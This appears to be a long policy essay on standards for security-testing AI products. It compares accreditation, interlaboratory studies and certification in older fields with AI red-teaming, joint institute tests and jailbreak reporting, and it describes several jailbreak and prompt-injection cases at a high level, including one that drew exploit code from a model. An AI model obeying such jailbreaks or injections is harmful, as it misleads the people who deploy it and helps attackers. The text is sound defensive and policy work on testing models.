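Results from Timm and colleagues suggest that even a crude test can indicate how vulnerable a model is to attacks the test doesn't include. They compared the success rates of random attacks and expert-built attacks across five types of harm and the two weaker models. The ten combinations ranked almost identically on both measures, with a correlation of 0.93, so a low-effort random search found much the same weak spots as a skilled person. However, both kinds of attack drew on the same 67 techniques, so the agreement is not evidence about attacks outside that collection. This method also can't rank models that resist every fixed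 attack.

BIML is right that such a test doesn't measure how secure a product is, but a standard can still reject a product that fails against public jailbreaks costing less than $100 to find. BIML's objections apply mainly to certifying a product as secure because of a high score, and much less to refusing a certificate because of a very low one.

The harder problem is that a company could treat the published minimum as its target and train its model to resist only the 67 techniques. This is a reason to keep some attacks secret, as MLCommons does with its attack prompts, to change them often, and to add adaptive testing.

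Outcome requirements should come first where a test is easy to run and a failure is clear, as is already true for much of jailbreaking and prompt injection. Process requirements are better for poisoning, for protecting model weights from state attackers, and for anything else a tester can't realistically try. ETSI could combine the two with a small change to EN 304 223, which already requires developers to test. The standard could also make them publish what attacker they assumed, how many attempts that attacker made and how many succeeded. Readers could then tell an afternoon's testing from two months' work, although there would still be no pass mark.

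## Who does the testing and whether testers agree

A standard that specifies the attacker, the test and the pass mark may still be of little use if the result depends on who runs the test. For example, FAR.AI's attacks on Grok 4.5 worked far more often when an experienced red-teamer assembled them than when a program drew them at random. Older fields limit this dependence by examining laboratories before allowing them to test, and by having several laboratories test the same thing.

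### How laboratories are checked

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. Before accrediting a laboratory under it, a national accreditation body sends assessors to watch the staff carry out the test, check that the equipment is calibrated and look for commercial pressure that could influence results. The laboratory must also estimate the uncertainty of its measurements and, where possible, compare its results with those of other laboratories. Accreditation covers only named tests, so accreditation for testing bullet-resistant vests does not cover attacks on smart cards. Laboratories that test cryptographic modules for FIPS 140-3 need this accreditation, as do Common Criteria laboratories in the United States and the European Union.

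A laboratory can check its equipment with a reference material, a sample whose properties are already known. NIST, for example, sells steel bars that break at a known energy. A laboratory that measures the toughness of steel can break a set of these bars to check whether its machine reads correctly.

In a proficiency test, a coordinator sends identical samples to many laboratories without revealing the accepted value. Each laboratory gets a score:

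z = (its result − accepted value) / expected spread

If the accepted value is 50, the expected spread is 4 and a laboratory reports 62, its score is 3. By convention, a laboratory that scores 3 or more in either direction has to find out what went wrong.

An interlaboratory study looks similar but examines the test method. Several competent laboratories follow the same written procedure on identical samples. If their results still differ widely, the procedure probably isn't specific enough.

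### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test on identical items with the same people and equipment. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories follow the same method. Suppose that three laboratories each attack three identical security doors:

| Laboratory | Minutes to break through | Average |
|---|---|---|
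| A | 20, 22, 24 | 22 |
| B | 24, 26, 28 | 26 |
| C | 28, 30, 32 | 30 |

The spread between laboratories comes from a short calculation:

1. Within each laboratory, the results have a variance of 4. The repeatability standard deviation is the square root of that, 2 minutes.
2. The three averages have a variance of 16.
3. Some of that variance would occur even if the laboratories were equally skilled, because an average of three tests is still uncertain. This part is 4/3, or about 1.3, which leaves 14.7 for real differences between laboratories.
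4. A single result from a randomly chosen laboratory varies for both reasons, so its variance is 4 + 14.7 = 18.7. The reproducibility standard deviation is the square root, 4.3 minutes.

Two results from the same laboratory will therefore usually be within about 6 minutes of each other, but two from different laboratories may be 12 minutes apart. With a pass mark of 25 minutes, laboratory A would fail the door and the other two would pass it. Laboratory A could not discover this disagreement by repeating its own test. A real study would need more laboratories, since three are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

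AI testers have an advantage over door testers because any number of laboratories can attack exact copies of the same model. No two doors are quite identical, and a door broken in one test can't be used in another.

### Who pays the laboratory

A competent laboratory may still have a reason to be lenient. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria set out the economic argument in 2009, and Patel restates it in the study of Common Criteria evaluations. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Vendors want a certificate quickly and cheaply, so a laboratory known for finding awkward flaws risks losing customers to a more lenient one. The buyer, who suffers if the product fails, has no say in the choice and can't tell from the certificate how strict the laboratory was. More than thirty countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, so a vendor can also look abroad for a laboratory.

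Buyers don't always object to shallow evaluations. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson describes how evaluation schemes came to act as a liability shield, especially in government and banking. An official who bought a certified product can point to the certificate if something goes wrong, and a shallow evaluation serves that purpose as well as a deep one.

An experiment with another kind of audit suggests that payment matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues compared pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid with auditors who were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew their readings might be rechecked. The second group was 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The researchers changed several conditions at once, so the result does not isolate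 the effect of who paid the auditors.

Reviewers who aren't paid by the vendor may still have too little time to test a product thoroughly. Anderson reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has about half a day of an engineer's time to review a medical device and usually sees only the paperwork. By comparison, he and his colleagues had two person-weeks to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops.

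### Why government certification disappointed

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study for Microsoft, Baker traces the history to the 1960s, when time-sharing had begun to let several people use one computer at once. Defence and intelligence agencies worried that ordinary users would read classified data, and many experts thought the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer, but calls it "at best a partial success" and attributes many of the failures to politics and policy.

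The US Department of Defense published its computer security criteria, known as the Orange Book, in the 1980s. It hoped that its own purchases would create a market for secure computers that other buyers would join. According to Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, this failed mainly because certification was expensive and only a few laboratories controlled it, and because the ratings did not suit civilian buyers. The ratings focused on keeping secrets from people without clearance, whereas a bank may worry more about someone altering its records.

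The Common Criteria later replaced the Orange Book and opened evaluation to commercial laboratories. This eased the laboratory shortage but let vendors choose which laboratory to use. Evaluations still often take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Nine ways an evaluation goes wrong

Patel examined how these evaluations work in practice, using the standards, published protection profiles, vendors' security targets, certification reports and earlier research. Patel also drew on experience evaluating network and server products at an accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. The classification includes types of failure that recur across vendors, correspond to a particular evaluator task, and could have been prevented by the vendor beforehand.

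| Type of failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary is too wide to document or leaves out what customers use |
| Conformance | The product lacks something that its protection profile requires |
| Claims | The documents list features that the product doesn't have |
| Evidence | The documents or test records can't support the verdict |
| Cryptography | The vendor can't account for chips and code bought from others |
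| Test coverage | Evaluators test least thoroughly where testing is hardest |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack |
| Guidance | The instructions don't lead to the configuration that the laboratory tested |
| Drift | The product or its settings change after certification |

Most of these failures begin before the evaluation does. For instance, a vendor may copy claims from an older product's documents, so the evaluator finds nine encryption options where the documents list twelve. Patel attributes only the limits of vulnerability analysis and the drift after certification to the evaluation model itself. Including these two is hard to reconcile with the rule that the list covers only failures the vendor could have prevented.

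Three of the nine directly concern whether two laboratories would agree. Test coverage depends partly on the evaluator's ingenuity. Testing how a device answers a connection is easy because the evaluator's own computer starts the connection. When the device has to start it, evaluators sometimes have to copy their tools onto the device and improvise, and the certificate does not record how much they managed to test.

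Vulnerability analysis varies even more because the evaluation manual can't contain a step for finding an unknown flaw. The result depends on the evaluator's skill and how much time is left.

A second evaluator may be unable to check the first one's record. For example, if a device correctly rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recorded traffic shows only that the connection closed, not why it closed.

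Patel's classification helps find weak points, but it rests on one evaluator's experience and gives no frequencies. So it can't show that evaluations usually fail, or that one laboratory is more lenient than another.

Critics of certification cite certified products that attackers later broke. Defenders reasonably reply that outsiders rarely see the flaws that vendors fixed in order to pass. The laboratory sends its detailed report to the national certification scheme for review, and the report stays confidential. Patel also argues that even a shallow vulnerability analysis reliably catches outdated components and simple flaws if the vendor lists its components honestly. I find this a persuasive defence of having evaluations at all. But because the reports are confidential, no one can measure how successful the evaluations are or check whether another laboratory would have found the same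 flaws.

### Three joint tests by AI institutes

The closest thing AI has to an interlaboratory study is a series of exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results on two public tests of ability:

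| Institute | School maths problems answered correctly | Reading comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The institutes' maths results at first differed by 6.5 percentage points. The institutes shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text the model could write before a cut-off. Correcting this reduced the standard deviation between institutes from 3.4 points to 0.9. This was good debugging, but it is weak evidence of reproducibility because the institutes had seen one another's results, whereas in a proficiency test each laboratory reports its results before seeing the others'.

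The reading scores differed by more than 9 points. The institutes had deliberately used different instructions for this test, and the American institute had spent extra time improving its instructions and had the model reason step by step. The standard deviation between the three scores was 4.7 points, more than ten times the margins that the British and American institutes gave for their own scores. A reader who saw only the British or American result would have greatly overestimated how precisely the model's ability was known.

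These tests had fixed questions with known answers, so they should have been among the easiest to reproduce. A laboratory that has to invent attacks has far more choices to make.

The second exercise, in early 2025, did include attacks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with material that included 251 jailbreak and prompt injection attempts. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and the other institutes mostly checked the answers in languages their staff spoke. Only Japan and Australia ran independent tests, in Japanese and Mandarin, with slightly different computing set-ups. These independent tests were the part most like an interlaboratory study, but the main findings give no figure for how far the institutes' results differed.

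The test language made a large difference. Japan's institute found that prompt injections against one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. Reviewers also disagreed about what counted as a failure. In Korea, four reviewers differed significantly over several answers, and some changed their own verdicts on a second reading. A French and an English reviewer reached opposite conclusions about answers with similar content, because only one thought the details were specific enough to act on.

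The third exercise, reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the other on hacking ability. In the first part, Singapore again ran the main tests, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. From the same set of results, the Canadian contribution gives a pass rate of 57.1 per cent for one model's safety in English, while the French contribution gives 60 per cent for the same model. The institutes may have differed in how they treated tasks that reviewers could not classify.

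In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran the same basic test on two open models to make sure their set-ups were consistent. Each then changed different settings, such as the randomness of the model's output or the length of its attempts. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it can't measure how much results differ between laboratories that run the same test with the same settings.

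The researchers also found that results varied within a single set-up. On 57 per cent of a collection of 79 hacking tasks, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The second model did so on 49 per cent. Faults in the test environment also affected the results. A search of the records found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

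The report is inconsistent about which model did worse when its output became more random. The statistical analysis identifies Model E, but the list of key findings names Model F, and UK AISI's official summary, *International joint testing exercise*, also names Model F. The error probably has no practical consequences, but it shows why laboratories need to publish enough detail for readers to catch mistakes.

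None of the three exercises measured how reproducible a security test is. The network has since turned some of its lessons into guidance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends scoring every model's answers with the same criteria and judge, but lets testers adapt their prompts to each model when they want to see its best performance. The document doesn't cover red-teaming. If red-teamers followed the same approach, their tests would differ most in the prompts, because the prompts are the attack in a jailbreak test.

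A proper study of whether laboratories agree would be fairly cheap to organise. A coordinator could freeze an open-weight model and its filters and give copies to at least six laboratories. Each would get the same attacker model, budget and judge, and would report its results before seeing the others'. The coordinator could also train some copies to obey hidden phrases or accept a known type of injection. These copies would serve as reference materials, because the coordinator would know which weaknesses the laboratories ought to find. Missing most of them would suggest a problem with a laboratory's methods, although planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

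### A market for AI assurance

Companies are already selling assessments of AI systems, though the methods are still unsettled. In September 2025 the British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which aims to build a profession of assessors through a voluntary code of ethics, agreed skills and better access to information. The government also set up an innovation fund. The British Measurement and Testing Association (BMTA) reports that the fund is paying for a Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards. A code of ethics relies mostly on assessors to police themselves, and Britain depends on UKAS, its national accreditation body, for stronger checks.

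In January 2026, UKAS accredited BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It was the first accreditation of its kind. UKAS has been watching certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India, and named BSI among the first seven nearing the end of the process. Accreditation bodies in other countries review UKAS. This chain of checks is long and well established, but the certificate covers how a company manages AI, and nobody in the chain has to test a product by attacking it.

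BSI also tests products. It launched new AI schemes in October 2026, and its services now include independent testing of language models that a customer has adapted, against "measurable criteria for quality, safety, and fitness for purpose". The accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover this work, because auditing a management system and testing a model require different skills. A buyer should therefore ask which accreditation, if any, covers a particular report. BSI has a separate, temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body to assess AI biometric systems under the EU's AI Act (BSI, 2026). Its assessors will have to judge whether these systems have "appropriate" cybersecurity, possibly before a harmonised standard defines the word.

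Organisations that evaluate the most advanced models have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of such organisations, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. These conditions address Anderson and Fuloria's complaint more directly than a test method could, because an evaluator that depends on the developer for money, access and permission to publish has reason to soften its findings. But AEF-1 appears to rely on evaluators to declare that they meet it, and those that fall short have an incentive not to admit it.

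*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complete system. Auditors would get confidential access to a company's models, records and staff, and would examine the company as a whole, including how it protects its systems from theft and misuse. Four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-4, which is not yet technically possible, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The levels describe confidence in the audit, so a company with poor security could in principle receive a very reliable audit.

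The proposal also covers checks on the auditors. They would disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. An accreditation programme would examine them, and an "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme, with the power to revoke accreditation. This body would be modelled on the American board that inspects the accountants of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on ways to fund auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit, but do not consider the problem solved. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or sell assurance, so they have an interest in the market growing, as well as the experience to know where it could go wrong.

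Some governments have started to require outside assessment. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Companies are exempt if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help increase their number.

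An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first such requirement in any American state. Unless an accreditation programme like the one Brundage and colleagues propose is running by then, companies may have to choose among auditors whose competence no outside body has examined.

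### Secret tests

The US government publishes some of its testing methods and withholds others. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released its draft practices for automated benchmarks for public comment (NIST, 2026), but the White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 does not disclose its metrics. The framework follows an executive order that set up a classified process for benchmarking models. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for that process.

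The White House framework measures how well a model can hack other systems. A model with a low score could still be very easy to jailbreak or hijack, so the framework cannot replace a security test standard, though a similar secret process could test how well models resist such attacks.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* argues for openness by analogy with cryptography. Federal agencies rely on public algorithms, and people trust NIST's newer ones partly because NIST chose them in the open. The analogy works well for test methods but less well for attacks. Publishing a test for AES doesn't help anyone break AES, but a jailbreak may work the day it is published on every model whose developer hasn't yet blocked it. Publishing the test questions also lets developers train on them.

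Secrecy makes mistakes in tests harder to find. In the joint exercises, the institutes found the faulty extraction of maths answers because they had exchanged code and records, and they found the misnamed file because someone could read the task. If a classified test contained a similar mistake, a developer who received a bad score would have no way to find it. The public also wouldn't know if a mistake had produced a good score.

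Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a compromise, according to the AI Security Institute's account of the network's 2026 meeting. Evaluators would be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about weapons or details of jailbreaks. For a security test standard, I would also have several accredited laboratories share the withheld material with each other. They could publish the attacker model, the budget, the rules for choosing attacks, the judge's error rates and how much their results differed. They could also release old attacks once developers had blocked them, so that outsiders could check the quality of past tests.

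Sharing test material with more laboratories makes mistakes easier to find but leaks more likely. A collection of jailbreaks for biological weapons should therefore be shared with very few laboratories, even if that gives a poor measure of how much results vary between laboratories. Prompt injections that make an email agent send a harmless message can be shared with many more.

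## What happens to a certificate when the product changes or is broken

Even a good laboratory's certificate covers only one version of a product in one configuration. Patel points out that both start to change as soon as the product ships. The vendor releases updates, and administrators alter settings, for instance by enabling an outdated cipher so that an old machine can still connect. The certificate stays the same, and nobody has the job of checking whether it still applies.

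### Patched or certified

When a certified product needs a security patch, the operator must either install the patch and leave the certified version, or keep the certified version and run code with a known flaw. Many government agencies can't ignore the certificate, because procurement rules oblige them to use certified products.

Certification schemes have procedures for carrying a certificate over to a new version. In the FIPS 140-3 programme, the procedure depends on the size of the change:

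- If the change doesn't affect security, the laboratory confirms this and NIST updates the certificate.
- If it affects some security features, but less than about 30 per cent of them, the laboratory tests those features and runs a regression test, which checks that everything else still works as before.
- A larger change makes the product a new module, which needs a complete validation.

Vendors can use a faster route for changes that only fix publicly known vulnerabilities, but the wait for a new module has often been more than a year. Version 3.1.2 of OpenSSL, an encryption library that many web servers use, came out in August 2023. Its cryptographic module received a FIPS 140-3 certificate 19 months later, in March 2025, the same month that support for the 3.1 series ended. Users could still run the certified module inside newer versions of the library, because the certificate covers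 only the module. In 2024 NIST began issuing interim certificates to shorten the queue. These follow a lighter review and last two years instead of five.

The January 2025 policy of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, lets providers run a patched update of a validated module before the update has its own certificate. This seems right, since attackers can exploit a published flaw within days. However, the update can introduce new flaws that no laboratory has looked for.

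### Three certified products that researchers broke

A certified product can turn out to be insecure because the test missed a flaw, the scope left out the part the attacker used, or something changed after certification, as the fibres in the Zylon vests did.

In October 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced ROCA, a flaw in a software library from the chipmaker Infineon. The library generated RSA keys, which are built from two secret prime numbers. To save time, it chose the primes from an unusually small set, so an attacker who had only the public key could work out the private key. The researchers estimated that this would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing for a common key length. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

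The test was at fault, because key generation was within the scope of the chips' certificates and the flaw was there from the start. Patel notes that some of these chips had certificates claiming resistance to attackers of high attack potential. Each key looked normal by itself, since its primes were real primes of the right size. The pattern showed only across many keys, and the Czech group noticed it while comparing millions of keys from different products, which a laboratory could also have done.

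EUCLEAK, a flaw that Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published in September 2024, was in another part of Infineon's software. One step in making a digital signature took a length of time that depended on a secret number. Someone who had the device for a few minutes, opened it and measured its electromagnetic emissions could later calculate the private key. By Roche's count, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

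This is a worse failure of testing than ROCA, because leaking emissions are among the first things a smart card laboratory checks. The 80 passes also probably involved far fewer than 80 independent attempts to find the flaw, because composite evaluations reuse earlier results.

The certificates overstated resistance to the attack, which scores roughly 24 points on the smart card table, well below the 31 that a chip needs for a High rating. Devising the attack took an expert more than a month with about €11,000 of equipment, which gives 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 points. Repeating it takes an expert less than a day with the same equipment, which gives 3 + 4 + 4 = 11. A stricter evaluator might add a few points for time and expertise.

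The affected products included the YubiKey 5, a popular login key whose owners cannot update its built-in software. Yubico, the manufacturer, had replaced Infineon's library in newer keys, but owners of older keys had to accept the risk or buy a new one.

The third case concerns Securam ProLogic electronic locks, which several brands of safe use. At the Def Con security conference in August 2025, Mark Omo and James Rowley showed two ways to open them within seconds. One abused a recovery function meant for locksmiths helping locked-out owners. The other extracted the code from the lock's electronics. Securam told *Wired* it would fix new products but would not update locks already in use.

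The problem here is mainly the scope of the testing. UL 687 relies on a separate listing for the lock. Securam sells these locks as UL-listed high-security locks, but the testing for that listing evidently did not treat the recovery function as a way in. A thief who uses that function can open a TL-30 safe in well under 30 minutes, even if the steel is as strong as its grade suggests.

### Whether higher levels mean fewer flaws

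Janovský and colleagues (2024) tried to find out whether certification works in general, which individual cases can't show. Their project, *sec-certs*, automatically analyses tens of thousands of documents from Common Criteria certifications and matches certified products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They found that some stricter assurance requirements were associated with fewer and less severe known vulnerabilities.

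This correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't establish cause, and it covers only known vulnerabilities. Suppose that a firewall and a smart card chip each contain 20 flaws. Researchers can download the firewall's software and find half of them. Finding the chip's flaws requires special equipment and confidential documents, so they find only one. The public record would then list ten flaws for the firewall and one for the chip, although each has 20.

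The type of product also affects the result. High assurance levels are common for smart cards, which run relatively little code, while operating systems and network devices have far more code that could contain mistakes. A fair comparison must hold product type, code size, age and the amount of outside research constant. Matching product names automatically also causes errors, and a flaw that a chipmaker fixes without disclosing it may never appear in the database.

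The project's map of references between certificates may be more useful than the correlation. After a break like ROCA, it can help users find the cards and passports that rely on the vulnerable chip. A similar register for AI would list the products built on each model.

### AI products that change under the same name

A buyer of a certified firewall can look up its version number, but buyers of AI services often have no version number for the whole system. Claude Fable 5, for example, went offline for almost three weeks and returned on 1 July 2026 with the same name but a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks one reported jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. A test from June could therefore understate both the product's resistance to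 that jailbreak and how often it refuses legitimate work.

Anthropic announced that change and has warned that the classifiers may change again in response to feedback. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but don't operate. A company may carefully test a product built on the model and then find that the model's developer has altered part of what it tested.

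Such changes can have a large effect. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. A well-known jailbreak got answers to 78 per cent of their harmful questions in March and 31 per cent in June. This change made the model more secure, but by June a buyer with only the March result would have overestimated the jailbreak's success rate by a factor of 2.5. The models are now old, but the problem is not specific to them.

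### What a retest rule would need

For AI, a rule like the one in FIPS 140-3 could have three tiers:

| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Faster servers or a new billing page, with the same outputs | Record it |
| System prompt, filter, fallback model or reasoning setting | Publish a new configuration number and run a short regression test |
| New weights, a new tool, or a new source of text that strangers can write to | Repeat the full test |

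The rule's tiers should depend on which part of the product changes. The size of the change, which the 30 per cent threshold uses, is not a reliable guide because one sentence in a system prompt may affect security more than a thousand lines of new code. A bad result in the regression test should lead to the full test.

Patel suggests that certified devices should have a command that reports whether they are still in the evaluated configuration. An AI service could return a configuration number with every answer. The developer could calculate it from the weights, prompts, filters and settings so that customers would notice any change without learning the prompts' contents. An auditor would still have to check occasionally that the developer calculates it honestly.

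MLCommons has proposed building its jailbreak benchmark into a company's regular operations, which could be the start of a short regression test. The test should also include newly generated attacks, in case the developer has trained the new version on the known ones. It should include harmless requests too, to check whether a filter has become too strict.

It can't be too short, either. Suppose that attacks on the certified version of an email agent succeeded 5 per cent of the time and an update raises this to 10 per cent. The tester raises the alarm if the number of successes is so high that an unchanged agent would reach it only about 3 per cent of the time:

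| Attacks in the regression test | Successes that raise the alarm | Chance of noticing the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 or more | 55% |
| 400 | 29 or more | 97% |

These figures assume independent attacks. A program can run 400 attacks quickly, so the test need not delay an update much. For an urgent fix, the rule should let the developer deploy first and test within, say, two weeks, with the certificate marked as provisional. Otherwise the rule would again force a choice between the patched version and the certified one.

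The last part is monitoring the product in use, which NIST also recommends. The certifier could run a few attacks each week through an ordinary customer account and look for unannounced changes. The developer would report successful attacks it found in its own records, and a serious one would suspend the certificate even if the product had not changed.

For software that changes daily, Patel raises the possibility of certifying the process that produces each version, or only a small, stable core of the software. Certifying only the core could suit agents with a simple guard around the model, such as a program that restricts where they may send files. The guard's certificate would stay valid however often the model changed.

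### How people report flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can use a system that took decades to develop. The flaw gets a CVE number, a public identifier whose record lists the affected versions. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10. Researchers usually give the vendor time to fix the flaw before they publish. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, and CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated such reports since 1988, normally allows 45.

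Jailbreaks fit this system badly. A CVE record can list version 4.2 as vulnerable and 4.3 as unaffected, but that is hard for a service without visible version numbers. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, and a new filter may block one wording but not a slight variation.

In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the software approach could carry over to AI. They suggested public programmes for reporting ways around safeguards, with or without rewards. These programmes would need a clear scope and reports that others can track and reproduce. They also warned that outside reports can't make up for weak security inside the company.

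Almost a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that little of this existed. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google directs users to in-product feedback buttons, which have no field for describing a method. Anthropic's confidentiality terms for its biological and chemical programme forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without permission. It is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

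Companies may have a legal reason to ignore reports, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models and so has an interest in better reporting channels, but anyone can read the confidentiality terms.

Google's explanation is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. The Fable 5 episode is some evidence against this, since Anthropic trained and deployed a targeted fix in less than three weeks. But that fix covered only one technique and blocked more harmless requests than before.

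The independent body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for paying bounties would also be a clearinghouse for reports. It would grade them on a common scale and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once. The researcher could publish after a limited period for repairs, and the body's statistics would show how long each company took to make them. Universities have built a first piece of this system, FLARE-AI, which forwards reports to CERT/CC. Companies already share some findings privately under a March 2025 agreement described in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The agreement may speed up repairs, but buyers don't see the results.

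### The Claude Fable 5 episode

The US government did not itself shut down access to Claude Fable 5, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave's wording suggests. Anthropic gives this account:

1. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive security work.
2. On 12 June, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.
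3. On 26 June, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations.
4. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that other companies had also reported jailbreaks, and that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. CNAS describes the order as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

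People disagreed about how serious the finding was. The administration stressed that its source was a highly credible partner. Anthropic at first described a potential narrow jailbreak supported only by "verbal evidence". Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the prompts were designed to support defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation.

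Anthropic later tested other models. Three less capable ones, including a competitor's open-weight model, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight that it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the report can repeat the test. Together with Moussouris's account, the result makes a low severity most likely. But the test covered only the examples in the report, so the technique might still have unlocked something that weaker models can't do.

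### What an agreed severity scale would have changed

Anthropic responded by drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls explicitly modelled on CVSS. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders add up scores for four criteria:

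- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

If the first score is zero, the grading stops at CJS-0. Graders may raise the final level above the total if the criteria understate the danger, but they may not lower it. The Frontier Model Forum proposal that Ferreira reported in November uses much the same ideas.

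Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would probably be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same things. CNAS proposes different criteria, including whether a jailbreak works when agents carry out long tasks, but it also considers whether the unlocked abilities were already available, so its scale would also have pointed to a low rating.

The first criterion makes the rating depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have rated highly, while one that reveals it today rates zero, because every scanner detects it. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond. But it also means that when one company releases a poorly protected model, jailbreaks of other companies' models get lower severity ratings, even though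 those models have not changed. The scale should therefore not be used as a pass mark for safeguards.

An agreed scale would probably not have prevented the order, which came three days after launch. Before anyone could apply a scale, someone had to obtain the report, reproduce the technique and try the same tasks on other models. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon over about two weeks. A scale also doesn't determine the response. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for reproducing and grading jailbreaks, with stronger responses for more severe ones.

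With such a process in place, the suspension might have lasted days instead of almost three weeks, and both sides would have been arguing about a specific test result. A third party would have had to assign the grade, because Anthropic had a product to get back on sale and Amazon had made the report. The Center was a plausible choice, since it tested the old and new safeguards anyway. Anthropic reports that the Center's researchers found both extremely strong. If that is accurate, their judgement would have been more useful on 12 June.
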